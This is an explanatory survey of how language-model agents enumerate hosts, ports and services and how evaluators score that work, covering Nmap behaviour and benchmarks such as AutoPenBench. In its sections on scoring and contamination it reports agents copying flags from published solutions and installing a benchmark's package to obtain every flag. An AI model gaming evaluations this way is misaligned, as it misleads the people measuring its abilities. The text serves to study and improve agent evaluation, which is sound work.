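# How well language-model agents enumerate networks and services

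## What enumeration is and how an agent does it

In computer security, enumeration means listing the live machines on a network, their open ports, and the services and software versions behind those ports. It is the part of reconnaissance, the information gathering before a security test or attack, that probes the network directly. Penetration testers, who attack an organization's systems with its permission, enumerate at the start of a job. Intruders do it too, and administrators use the same tools to keep an inventory. A machine or port missed during enumeration usually gets no further attention, so mistakes at this stage carry into all later work.

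Scanners, which follow fixed rules, have long done most of the probing. Since 2023 researchers have also used agents, which are language models that run commands in a loop, reading each command's output before choosing the next. An agent normally runs the same scanners a person would, so anyone judging an agent needs to know what those scanners can and cannot detect.

### Addresses, ports and services

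Every device on a network has an IP address, a number such as 10.0.5.20 that other machines use to reach it. A subnet is a block of neighbouring addresses, and the number after a slash gives its size. A /24 holds 256 addresses, a /16 holds 65,536, and the private range 10.0.0.0/8 holds about 16 million. Much of that space can be unused. *Host Discovery*, a page in the manual for the free scanner Nmap, mentions companies with fewer than a thousand machines that use the whole 10.0.0.0/8 range.

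A single machine may run a web server, a database and a remote-login program at once. Port numbers keep their traffic apart, and a service is a program that answers on one of those numbers. The two main transport protocols, TCP and UDP, each have 65,536 port numbers. By convention, web servers use TCP port 80, encrypted web traffic uses 443 and the remote-login service SSH uses 22. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official list, but nobody has to follow it. The list, IANA's *Service Name and Transport Protocol Port Number Registry*, includes a warning that traffic on a registered port need not belong to the assigned service.

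TCP sets up a connection before any data moves. The client sends a packet marked SYN, the server replies with SYN/ACK, and the client answers with ACK. Both sides then number the data they send and resend whatever gets lost. Eddy's 2022 standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, describes the result as a reliable, in-order stream of bytes. UDP has no setup, numbering or resending. The sender sends a packet, and the program at the other end may or may not reply. This makes a large difference to a scanner, because an open TCP port normally replies to the first packet and an open UDP port often doesn't.

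### The stages, in order

Host discovery comes first because trying every port at every address takes too long. A /16 subnet has over four billion combinations of address and TCP port. By default, Nmap sends each address four probes: two kinds of ICMP request, including the ordinary ping, and a TCP packet to each of ports 80 and 443. It counts an address as live if it gets a reply. A firewall that drops the probes can hide a live machine, and some firewalls send refusals on behalf of addresses that have no machine, which makes those addresses look live. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US standards institute NIST, points out that scans also miss machines that are switched off. The count also depends on the scanner. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), a retrospective on a tool for scanning the whole Internet, reports that the rival scanner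 Masscan finds notably fewer hosts than ZMap, though the two take much the same approach.

The next step is to scan the ports of the hosts that answered. For TCP, Nmap's default method, described in *TCP SYN (Stealth) Scan (-sS)*, is to send the opening SYN packet and wait for a reply. A SYN/ACK means the port is open, and a reset means it is closed. If no reply comes after a retry, Nmap labels the port "filtered" because a firewall is probably blocking it. By default, Nmap scans 1,000 TCP ports. According to Nmap's *Coping Strategies for Long Scans*, a comprehensive audit needs all 65,536 ports for both TCP and UDP, although fewer than 100 are in common use.

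UDP scans are slower and less conclusive than TCP scans. Most services discard the empty packet that a scanner sends, so if no reply comes, the port may be open or a firewall may be blocking it. Nmap reports such a port as "open|filtered". Closed ports do reply, but many systems limit the rate of those replies. Some Linux versions allow only one a second, so scanning every UDP port on one machine takes more than 18 hours, according to Nmap's *UDP Scan (-sU)*. Some testers skip UDP for this reason, which the same page calls a mistake because name servers (DNS) and device management (SNMP) both use it.

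After finding an open port, a scanner still has to identify the program using it. The quick way is to look up the port number in a table, and Nmap ships with one of about 2,200 well-known services. Version detection gives more detail. The scanner connects to the port, collects any banner (the text a service sends to identify itself), then sends requests designed for particular services and compares the replies with a database. Nmap's *Service and Version Detection* reports that this database has about 6,500 patterns for more than 650 protocols. Identifying a product and version from its responses is called fingerprinting.

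In the last stage, which has no fixed end, the tester inspects individual services more closely. The tester uses a service much as an ordinary client would, for example by fetching pages from a web server, reading its certificate, or asking a file server which folders it shares without a password. The tester chooses these requests based on the results of the earlier stages.

### What a scan establishes

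Suppose a default scan with version detection, run against one machine, gives the following invented result, and the other 996 ports are closed:

```
PORT      STATE     SERVICE     VERSION
22/tcp    open      ssh         OpenSSH 8.9p1 (protocol 2.0)
80/tcp    open      http        Apache httpd 2.4.52
3306/tcp  filtered  mysql
8443/tcp  open      https-alt?
```

The STATE column is the most reliable part. Something replied on ports 22, 80 and 8443, and no usable reply came from 3306. But the column only describes how the ports appeared from one place at one time. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* notes that a port can look open from the same network and filtered from across the Internet. An open port also may not have a usable program behind it. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2023) probed random samples of Internet addresses and found that, on average, 16% of apparent services on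 popular ports and 40% on less popular ones never acknowledged any data. Many of these were firewalls and similar devices answering on a machine's behalf.

Some names in the SERVICE column are based on evidence and others are guesses. The names on ports 22 and 80 come from replies. The question mark on 8443 means that no reply matched the database, so the name comes from the lookup table. The name "mysql" on port 3306 also comes from the table, since the scanner never reached a program there.

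The accuracy of a guess from the table depends heavily on the port. Izhikevich and colleagues found in November 2019 that 86% of the hosts responding on port 80 used HTTP, the web's protocol, but only 9% of those responding on port 502 used Modbus, the industrial-control protocol assigned to that port. They also found that just 3% of all HTTP services were on port 80, so a scan of that port alone misses most web servers. These figures are for the public Internet, and a company's internal network may look quite different.

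An administrator can change the banner text behind the VERSION column. Nmap's *Service and Application Version Detection* mentions administrators who fake a version number to make an old service look patched. More often, a patched service can look old, because software distributors often back-port security fixes, that is, add them to an older release. A tester can use "Apache 2.4.52" to find known weaknesses to check, but it doesn't prove that the server has any of them.

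Finally, the scan left out more than 64,000 TCP ports and all of UDP. Some of those ports may be open, so "no other open ports" would be a fair summary only of the 1,000 ports tried.

### The agent loop

NIST observed in 2008 that port scanning was highly automated but interpreting the results was not. An agent takes over that interpretation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes the basic design as a cycle in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out and reasons over the result.

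An agent enumerates a network in a loop. A prompt gives the model its goal, the addresses it may probe and the available tools, and the model writes a command. Since a model only produces text, other software has to run the command and return the output. The model or the surrounding software then updates notes on what the agent has found and tried, and these go into the next prompt. The loop ends when the model's output marks the job as finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

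The harness is the software around the model that runs commands, stores what the agent has learned and limits what the agent may do. A harness can be very simple. Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, has a 56-kilobyte package called *mcp-kali-server* that passes commands from a chat program to a Linux terminal. SQ Magazine reported that on 25 February 2026 the makers of Kali Linux publicized a setup built on this package. In their example, a user asks in plain English for a scan of a named host and, if there is a web server, a check for a file called security.txt. Other harnesses parse the scanner's output into a database or block commands aimed at addresses outside the permitted range. Results reported for a model therefore always describe the model working in a particular harness.

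The model uses its judgement to choose a scan, read the output, identify the software and choose the next probe.

In an example on Nmap's UDP page, a plain UDP scan of 1,000 ports on a heavily firewalled machine took five and a half seconds and left every port ambiguous. Adding version detection revealed a name server on port 53, but the scan took about an hour. A third scan, restricted to the 100 most common ports and the most likely probes, found the same server in 13 seconds. An agent that ran only the first scan would miss the server, and nothing later in its log would look wrong unless the agent had noted the ambiguity.

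Reading the output can be hard because a single scan can run to hundreds of lines, enough to strain some models' context windows. The model has to distinguish "filtered" ports from "closed" ones and copy every address, port and version into its notes without dropping or adding any.

An agent has to use judgement to identify software when the scanner has no match, as on port 8443 above, or when a service's banner is inconsistent with its behaviour. The model may recognize a reply that no stored pattern covers, but it may also name a product with more confidence than the reply supports.

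The agent must then choose its next probe. After the invented scan, it could investigate the unexplained port 8443, read the pages on port 80, or scan the ports that the first scan skipped. A scripted tool always follows its rules, whereas an agent can follow the most promising lead or just as easily pursue a poor one and forget the rest.

### The 2023 demonstration

Moskal, Laney and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that a model could complete this loop. In *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*, they used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They first pasted the output of an Nmap scan into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The scan showed 999 closed ports and one open port, used by a file-transfer (FTP) server. The summary correctly gave the machine's address, the FTP server's product and version, the likely operating system, and the fact that the scan had detected no other open ports.

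They then automated the process with three prompts used in turn. The first had the model choose the stage of the campaign, the second had it write the command, and the third had it summarize the output and judge whether the command had worked. A controller ran the commands in a sandbox containing a single target, Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. The model chose reconnaissance, wrote a working Nmap command and reported the services, ports and version numbers. Its instructions had told it to keep all such details in its summaries.

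For early 2023 this was a striking result, since nobody had written a parser for the demonstration to read Nmap's output or scripted the step from the scan to the next action. It showed that the approach was feasible but gave little evidence of how often it would work. Moskal and colleagues supplied the target's address, so the model never had to find a host. The scan that ChatGPT summarized covered 1,000 TCP ports and no UDP ports. One correct summary is also weak evidence of a low error rate, since a model that got half of such summaries wrong would still have an even chance of passing a single trial.

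The paper includes repeated runs, ten for each of ten services and ten more with no port open, but these scored whether the model could match a service to a working attack, so they show only a little about enumeration. With no ports open, the model sensibly proposed more reconnaissance every time. With only a login service exposed, some of its responses proposed attacks on FTP, file-sharing and database software that was not present. The agent also tended to go straight for an attack instead of inspecting a service more closely by using it normally to explore insecure settings. The researchers never scored the model's list of services against a complete record of the target, so the paper gives neither recall (the share of the services present that the model found) nor precision (the share of the services it reported that were present).

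## How to measure an agent's enumeration

Evaluators measure recall and precision by comparing an agent's list of services with the ground truth, their own complete record of what is on the network. Live networks seldom come with such a record, so evaluators usually build a test network. They then decide what counts as found, set limits on time and steps, repeat the runs and keep the logs.

### Setting up the test

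The best ground truth is the configuration of the test network. The evaluator chooses which services to install on which machines and ports, and writes them down before any agent runs. A scan is a weaker basis because it can miss the same services as the agent's own scans. If the evaluator's scan skipped UDP, for example, an agent that correctly reported a name server on UDP port 53 would lose marks for it. Scanning every port once from the agent's position is still worthwhile, because a service may have failed to start or may be behind a firewall that no agent could get past.

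Ready-made practice machines often lack a complete list of their weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 prototypes that use language models for attacks. One prototype's designers tested it on Metasploitable 2, the machine from the 2023 demonstration, and listed the kinds of weakness it contains. Other guides to the machine list more, so any claim about the share of weaknesses found is invalid. GOAD, a Windows practice network, has no authoritative list of weaknesses, so in their own work with it Happe and Cito could only count the machines and accounts that their agent took over.

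Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, argue that evaluators should keep revising the ground truth. They score agents on the security weaknesses the agents report in web applications, and nobody can list every weakness in a realistic application beforehand. They recommend that experts periodically review reported weaknesses that are missing from the ground truth, add the real ones, and score the runs again. A list of open ports on a purpose-built network should need few such corrections.

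The next step is to decide what counts as found. An agent can find a machine and miss its ports, or find a port and misidentify the program behind it, so machines, ports and programs each need their own score. Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, simulated agents exploring networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines. They reported the share of machines found (host recall) separately from the share of ports found (port recall). Port recall ranged from 0% to 100% across the 24 configurations, but host recall was 100% in all of them, so counting only machines would have shown no difference between them.

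An agent's score also depends on whether findings are counted in the scanner's output or in the agent's final report, which is what a user would receive. A port may appear in the output but never reach the report. Scoring both against the same ground truth shows how many services the scan found but the agent left out of its report.

Limits on time and steps can decide the result. Örsdemir and colleagues gave every simulated run 600 seconds, regardless of network size, and a scan still running at the deadline returned nothing. Most configurations ran out of time before they began fingerprinting, and the researchers recommend larger budgets for larger networks. Happe and Cito found limits of 15 to 60 steps, or 10 minutes to 48 hours, in the papers they reviewed, and recommend allowing at least 32 steps. A step is an odd unit for enumeration, though, because one Nmap command can probe a single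 port or a whole subnet. Agents therefore do better with broad scans when steps are tightly limited and with quick scans when time is short.

The evaluator rebuilds the network before each run and saves every command, its full output and the agent's notes. Without these logs, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent failed to scan a port or scanned it and overlooked the result. The record should name the harness as well as the model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested the same GPT-5 model in three general-purpose coding agents on 104 web-security challenges. The three agents solved 70, 57 and 58 challenges in the first pass.

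### Recall, precision and Jaccard similarity

Suppose a test network has 40 open services. An agent reports 34, of which 30 are real. It also gives the right product and version for 18 of those 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30 real services reported ÷ 40 present | 75% |
| Precision | 30 real services reported ÷ 34 reported | 88% |
| Jaccard similarity | 30 on both lists ÷ 44 on either list | 68% |
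| Full identification | 18 with correct product and version ÷ 40 present | 45% |

The 44 in the third row are the 40 services present plus the four false ones. Jaccard similarity falls both when an agent misses services and when it reports false ones, so it is useful for ranking agents but doesn't show which kind of error they made. An agent that reported 27 services, all real, would also score about 68%, as would one that reported all 40 plus 19 that didn't exist. Those two agents need very different fixes, so it is worth publishing recall and precision as well.

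Another common summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 81% here. The F0.5 score gives precision more weight. For enumeration, recall usually deserves more weight, because a false entry means the tester runs another probe, whereas a missed service may never get any attention.

Plain accuracy, the share of all ports that the agent classified correctly, is useless for this purpose. If the 40 services were on TCP ports of 20 machines, which have about 1.3 million TCP ports between them, an agent that reported nothing would be more than 99.99% accurate.

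The choice of denominator also matters. The agent identified the right product and version for 18 services, which is 45% of those on the network but 60% of those it found. The 60% measures only how well the agent identifies services it has found, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how well it enumerates the whole network.

### How end-to-end tests mask errors

Many published results include none of these figures because they come from end-to-end tests, which score only whether the agent reached a final goal. That goal is usually to find a flag, a secret string hidden on the target, as in capture-the-flag security contests.

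Suppose an agent identifies half of its targets and exploits 80% of those, so it succeeds on 40% of all targets. That 40% greatly understates its exploitation skill and doesn't show where it failed. Out of 100 targets, the agent fails on 60, and it fails on 50 of those because it never identified them. An agent that identified 80% of its targets and exploited half of those would also score 40%, though its main weakness would be exploitation.

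This is error masking, in which an early failure in enumeration is recorded as a lack of later skills that the agent never got to try. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify a weakness in a web application but exploited it once the researchers supplied the answer. Dividing the end-to-end score by the identification rate only partly corrects for this. In the invented case, it recovers the 80%, but only for the targets that the agent identified, which may have been easier to exploit.

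Masking can also make an agent's enumeration look better than it is. If only one of 40 services leads to the flag, an agent that finds only that service can get full marks with a recall of 2.5%.

### Four ways to score a run

Scoring only the final goal is easy and leaves little room for argument, which may explain why it is common. All the papers in Happe and Cito's review, which covered work up to May 2025, reported whether the agent succeeded or failed at each task. Only six of the 18 prototypes came with an analysis of intermediate steps.

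Milestones give partial credit for steps on the way to the goal. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) includes milestones for identifying the target machine and its open service. Milestones are easy to define too narrowly. Happe and Cito describe one that names the tool "cme", so an agent using the newer version, "nxc", might get no credit. They recommend defining each step by its result. Even then, milestones normally cover only steps toward the flag, so an agent gets no credit for finding the other services on the network.

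In stage-by-stage scoring, the evaluator gives the agent correct input for each stage and scores each output separately. This prevents early mistakes from lowering later scores, but the agent works from cleaner information than it would have gathered itself. A benchmark may also leave out enumeration. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, starts every model from a profile of the target that fixed tools collected.

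The fourth method is to inspect the logs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges. For each of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, the paper locates the flag's first appearance in the log and checks whether the agent had attacked the target before that point. An executed attack supported 72.9% of the flags. Another 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers verified, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

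Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the order of the models, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new rankings. In one run, the agent couldn't reach its target and copied the flag from a written solution in the contest organizers' public code repository. Conventional scoring counts that run as a success, but the score isn't evidence that the agent enumerated anything.

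Milner and colleagues also classified 52% of all the agents' steps as reconnaissance, a broader category than enumeration. The most common technique, probing a live service, made up 27% of the reconnaissance steps. Still, a score based on the flag alone gives no direct information about more than half of the agents' activity.

Reading logs is slow and may be hard to automate. A simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag could barely distinguish supported flags from unsupported ones. The same command can be part of honest analysis in one run and reveal the answer by luck in another, depending on what came before it.

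### Language models as graders

Researchers often have a language model read the logs or reports. Milner and colleagues used two graders, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, to reduce any bias towards models from a grader's own family. Security researchers then rejudged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the graders' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that the agent had genuinely solved the challenge, and with 86.7% of those that it had obtained the flag from the target without demonstrating an exploit. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell (2025) had models judge whether agents' actions met a detailed list of yes-or-no criteria. Measured against human experts' judgements, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.83, so relying on it alone would produce a fair number of wrong judgements.

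Conde and colleagues limit their grader to deciding whether one reported weakness and one entry in the ground truth describe the same thing. A reported weakness may match several entries at this stage. A conventional algorithm then pairs reported weaknesses with entries, using each at most once, so an agent gains nothing by reporting the same weakness repeatedly.

The researchers tested this on 50 reports that experts had already labelled, 25 real and 25 false. The grader they chose, GPT 5.4 Mini, misclassified about one of the 50 on average. That is encouraging, but they chose it based on its performance on these same reports, and its error rate could well be higher on vaguer ones.

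An evaluation of enumeration can avoid most of this trouble because an ordinary program can compare addresses, protocols and port numbers exactly. Product names are harder, since "Apache httpd 2.4.52" and "Apache 2.4.52 (Ubuntu)" should count as the same answer, but a table of accepted names will cover most cases. A model is useful mainly for turning a free-form report into a list, and a person can check a sample of the results. Small grading errors matter most when two agents have similar scores. If the grader is wrong about 5% of entries, a lead of three percentage points may be due to grading errors.

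### Memorized machines and looked-up answers

Descriptions of public test machines and their solutions end up in models' training data, so an agent may answer from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared the same agents on a public set of old challenges and on live contests with new challenges. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Contamination may account for part of that gap, but the new challenges may also have been harder. The evidence that an agent looked up answers is more direct. With web search, one agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. In one run the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which gave it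 access to all the flags.

This matters more in some tests than in others. Of the unsupported flags that Milner and colleagues examined, only 17 involved memory or an outside source. In 151 cases, the challenge had exposed the flag to the agent, which is a fault in the test's design.

Contamination can inflate an agent's enumeration score. Metasploitable 2 has been public for years, and guides to it list its open ports. A model that recognized the machine from a single banner could list the other services from memory and get excellent recall without scanning for them. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before each run, but they note that this doesn't rule out prior knowledge of how a challenge works. Happe and Cito recommend randomizing user names, machine names, passwords and file paths. For enumeration, an evaluator should also move services to unexpected ports, remove a few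 and change some versions. An agent that reported the standard list from memory would then miss real services and report false ones, which would lower both recall and precision.

### Single runs

Language models vary their output, so two runs of the same agent on the same network can produce different results. Dhakal and colleagues ran their best GPT-5 agent over the 104 challenges twice. It solved 70 each time, but not the same 70. It solved 59 challenges in both runs and 81 in at least one, so the outcome changed on 22. The average, the number solved every time and the number solved at least once are all useful because they measure different things.

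Happe and Cito found a median of five runs per model in the papers they reviewed, though some had only one. They recommend at least five. Averages from so few runs are still rough, so it helps to report the spread as well.

Someone testing a real network might pool the lists from several runs. Pooling can never lower recall, but it may lower precision, because false reports accumulate too. Conde and colleagues observed both effects when they pooled three runs of each agent. The agent Strix, running on Claude Sonnet, nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. The agent PentAGI, running on the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its pooled F0.5 score fell below its single-run average. The two agents' single-run F1 scores differed by about 12%, but with three runs each, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Conde and colleagues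 recommend publishing the size of a difference alongside the significance test, because a test on so few runs can easily miss a real effect.

### Small, quiet test networks

Most test networks are much smaller than the networks that agents are supposed to work on. In Happe and Cito's review, all but two of the test setups used single machines as targets, and the agent usually received the target's address or a direct connection to it. Such a test doesn't measure host discovery, and it produces too little scan output to strain the model's context window. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets.

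Test networks are also quieter than real ones. Happe and Cito point out that they usually lack scheduled jobs, active users, and defenders who respond to an attack. On a real network, a laptop may leave between two scans, or a firewall may start blocking the scanner halfway through. The agent then has to reconcile contradictory results, which it rarely has to do on a static network. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and Hong (2025) similarly argue that capture-the-flag tests build in prior knowledge and remove complexity, so the resulting estimates are far from real practice.

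A test on a live network rarely has a complete ground truth. The evaluator can measure precision by checking each reported service, but cannot calculate recall without knowing what the agent missed. The evaluator can partly solve this by adding machines with known services to the network and measuring recall on those alone. The result would apply to the rest of the network only to the extent that the added machines resembled it.

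## Finding hosts and open ports

In October 2024, Gioacchini and colleagues released the AutoPenBench benchmark with results for an agent running on GPT-4o, the best of the six models they had tried. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the results are still worth reading in detail because four of the tasks depend on finding a single service and the researchers tracked how far the agent got on the tasks it failed.

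### How AutoPenBench works

Of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks, 22 are exercises like those in introductory security courses, and 11 use real software with a publicly known vulnerability. The agent works from a Kali Linux machine and usually has to find a target on the network, break into it and read a hidden flag. It can take at most 30 steps for an exercise and 60 for a task with real software.

Enumeration can be a small part of an exercise. In the published log of the easiest one, the agent was given a /24 subnet to search. Its first command checked all 256 addresses and found one live machine in eight seconds. Its second scanned 1,000 TCP ports on that machine, with version detection, and found SSH on port 22 in half a second. The agent then started guessing passwords.

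Each task has two sets of milestones. Command milestones are specific results, such as finding SSH on port 22. Stage milestones group these into phases such as target discovery and exploitation. GPT-4o also served as the grader, using the agent's log to judge whether it had reached each command milestone, and the researchers could correct these judgements by hand. The agent's progress rate is the share of command milestones it reached.

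### The four scanning tasks

In two of the scanning tasks, the target runs SSH over TCP, and in the other two it runs SNMP over UDP. In each pair, the service is on its standard port in one task and a non-standard port in the other. An efficient solution takes three or four commands.

| Service | Port | Agent alone | Agent with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH (TCP) | Standard | Found | Found |
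| SSH (TCP) | Non-standard | Found | Found |
| SNMP (UDP) | Standard | Missed | Found |
| SNMP (UDP) | Non-standard | Missed | Missed |

The agent spent about an hour looking for SSH. The scans in the published log took seconds, so the agent probably scanned far more than it needed to or used slow settings. The benchmark did little to discourage this, because an hour-long scan can count as one step. On a real job, spending an hour on one service would be a serious problem.

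SNMP is harder to find because it runs over UDP, which Nmap's default scan leaves out. In a later version of the paper, from November 2025, Gioacchini and colleagues add that the agent couldn't use Nmap's scripting engine without guidance. The engine runs scripts that send particular services more detailed requests than an ordinary scan does.

The progress rates suggest that the agent made no progress on these two SNMP tasks. It failed three of the six network-security tasks, the two for SNMP and one that called for intercepting traffic between two machines. Its progress rates on the three averaged 0.08 and ranged from 0 to 0.25, so it must have scored 0.25 on one task and zero on the other two. The agent identified the machines in the interception task, so the zeros must be for the SNMP tasks. The first milestone in a task is normally to find the target machine, and the agent apparently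 didn't get credit even for that.

In a second set of runs, a person gave the agent one sub-task at a time, read its report and chose the next sub-task. The first sub-task might be to identify the target and its active services. With this help, the agent found SNMP on the standard port. When SNMP ran on a non-standard port, the agent reached one of four milestones, so it probably found the machine but not the service.

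The one success is weak evidence of better enumeration because the person guiding the agent already knew the vulnerabilities. Someone testing an unknown network can't steer an agent towards UDP the way someone who knows the target runs SNMP can. The remaining failure is easier to excuse because a full UDP scan is so slow.

### Real software and Nmap's labels

The autonomous agent located the target in all 11 real-world tasks but completed the next stage, reconnaissance, in only six (55%). Gioacchini and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's reliance on the service information in Nmap's output. It often failed to query the service itself to identify the running application.

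Two of the applications the agent had to recognize were GeoServer, which publishes map data, and Bludit, which manages websites. Both run behind a web server, and Nmap may identify the web server without identifying the application. A port scan that reports "http" on port 8080 is correct, but it omits the application's name, which the agent needs for the next step. Fetching a page is often enough to identify the application. In the paper's example of successful reconnaissance of GeoServer, the agent scanned the machine and then requested a page from port 8080.

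The agent solved one of the 11 tasks (9%). The success rates for each stage imply that it failed five tasks at reconnaissance, one at finding the vulnerability, three at exploitation and one at reading the flag. Reconnaissance was therefore the most common point of failure, which the final score alone doesn't show.

With human guidance, the agent completed reconnaissance on all 11 tasks. Part of the improvement may have come from a change in the harness, which cleared the guided agent's working memory after each sub-task and kept only a short report, so the model had less old output to read. Because the experiment changed the guidance and the memory together, their separate effects are unknown.

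### Proficient "in all cases"

Gioacchini and colleagues write that the agent was proficient at network discovery "in all cases" and identified target systems and their active services. This seems inconsistent with their own results for SNMP, where the agent missed the service twice and seems to have scored no progress. The 2025 version narrows the claim to "basic" network discovery but still applies it to every case, and to services as well as machines.

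The agent reliably found machines that answered ordinary probes, including every real-world target. It also found the target in all ten runs of each of two exercises. It could find TCP services, though sometimes slowly. These results contain no evidence that it could find UDP services by itself.

Even the results that show agents working reliably come from an easy test. The benchmark gives the agent one target system at a time, so finding the hosts may mean identifying the only live address in a subnet, which an agent can do with one standard command. It doesn't have to decide which of hundreds of machines to scan first or keep track of those it has already covered.

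Some models of the time failed even the easiest exercise, which has eight command milestones. The researchers ran six models on it five times each. GPT-4o solved it every time. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 5% progress, or two milestones in total over its five runs. OpenAI's o1-preview also failed all five runs, largely because its safeguards blocked the work. A low score in such a test can mean that a model refused to scan a network, in which case the score doesn't measure how well it can scan.

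### Later scores on the same benchmark

Agents have since done much better on AutoPenBench as a whole, though the first gains were small. *Pentest-R1* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained for penetration testing scored 24.2%, against 21.2% for GPT-4o, a lead of one task out of 33.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer open-weight models. The strongest, Kimi-K2.5, solved 52.5% of the tasks on a single try in a very simple harness, and 60.6% with 16 tries per task. It solved 72.7% with up to 16 tries in the researchers' own harness, which diagnosed each failure and revised the agent's prompts, stored knowledge and handling of output before trying again.

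They also ran the four models in AutoPenBench's original agent, which solved between 27% and 42% of the tasks even with four tries at each. Kimi-K2.5 scored 42%, lower than its score from one try with the simple harness. The original agent clearly limited the newer models, and its design may have limited GPT-4o too.

These totals cover everything from scanning to cryptography, so they don't show whether the newer agents can find SNMP. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each category. Its agent uses Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model trained further on penetration-testing material, including solutions to more than 1,000 practice machines. The agent solved 24 of the 33 tasks, including five of the six in network security. Those six include the four scanning tasks, so it must have solved at least three of the four, including at least one of the two SNMP tasks.

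That is a real improvement on GPT-4o's result, but the conditions differed. The prompts Phung and colleagues describe can include partial information about the target, such as hints about protocols or services already observed. A hint that mentions SNMP would remove most of the difficulty of finding it. They also didn't score reconnaissance separately. Before the extra training, Qwen3-32B solved three of the six network-security tasks, the same number as GPT-4o.

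Fan and colleagues caution against ranking published AutoPenBench scores, because papers differ in how much autonomy the agent had, how many attempts it got and what counted as success. The scores still show that the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

### A simulation of larger networks

The November 2026 simulation by Örsdemir and colleagues was designed to show what happens on a network of hundreds of machines, which a benchmark with one target at a time can't do. Its networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines had 10, 136 and 1,295 open ports respectively, not counting decoys, and 15% of the live machines were workstations with no open ports.

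On a test network of 30 containers, the researchers measured how long Nmap took to scan each type of machine. They also measured how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running on their own hardware, performed in a real harness. The simulation combined these measurements with assumptions, including the parameters of a stronger model meant to represent a leading commercial one.

Each run had a 600-second limit, which covered the model's replies, any checks on its commands and the scans. The researchers repeated every setting 20 times with different random draws.

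The researchers compared two ways for a model to direct network scans. In the host-by-host loop, the model is given the current list of machines and open ports and picks one machine to scan. The harness runs the scan, updates the list and prompts the model again. In the batched loop, the model proposes a scan and a batch size for a group of machines, and the harness scans them batch by batch without prompting the model for each batch. The researchers used only the host-by-host loop in the real harness and tested batching only in simulation.

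The table gives average port recall, with no checks on the model's commands.

| Model and method | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, host by host | 75.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batches | 100% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Stronger model, host by host | 100% | 52.2% | 5.4% |
| Stronger model, batches | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two larger networks, the method mattered far more than the model. Llama, working in batches, found nearly all the open ports on 1,000 machines, while the stronger model, working host by host, found about one in twenty. Most of Llama's proposals were useless, but one usable plan is enough to start many scans. The result therefore mainly measures how the harness divides up the work. A scanner can already cover a whole subnet in one command, and the batched loop lets the agent take advantage of that.

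### Where the time goes

With 1,000 machines on the network, each iteration of the stronger model's host-by-host loop took 10.8 seconds on average, so the model completed 56 iterations before the deadline. At one machine per iteration, it could cover at most 5.6% of the network. Its port recall was 5.4%, close to that limit, so choosing machines more skillfully would not have raised it much.

To separate the model's delay from the scanner's, the researchers replaced the model with an idealized scripted planner. Scanning all 1,000 machines one at a time would still have taken 1,713 seconds, nearly three times the time limit. By the deadline, the planner had scanned 387 machines and found 508 of the 1,295 ports, a recall of 39%. That is roughly the best any agent could do under these conditions while scanning one machine at a time.

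The gap between 39% and 5.4% comes mostly from waiting for the model. Judging by the stand-in's figures, scans take an average of 1.7 seconds of the 10.8-second loop. The simulation gives the stronger model a base reply time of 6 seconds, plus 0.2 seconds for every thousand tokens (words or word fragments) in the prompt. A faster model would narrow the gap but wouldn't shorten the scans.

Batching reduces the number of decisions the model makes. It also shortens the scan, because Nmap scans the machines in a batch in parallel. In the simulation, a batch takes as long as its slowest machine plus 0.15 seconds for each machine added, so an extra machine adds far less time than the 1.7 seconds it takes on average to scan one alone. With the stronger model's initial batch size of 64, 16 batches cover the whole network.

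The short deadline makes the contrast look larger than it would be on a real job. At 10.8 seconds per loop, and assuming as the simulation does that 85% of its proposals are useful, the stronger model would need about three and a half hours to scan 1,000 machines one by one. That is slow and wasteful, but it could be acceptable to a tester who has a week.

### When the scan log fills the context window

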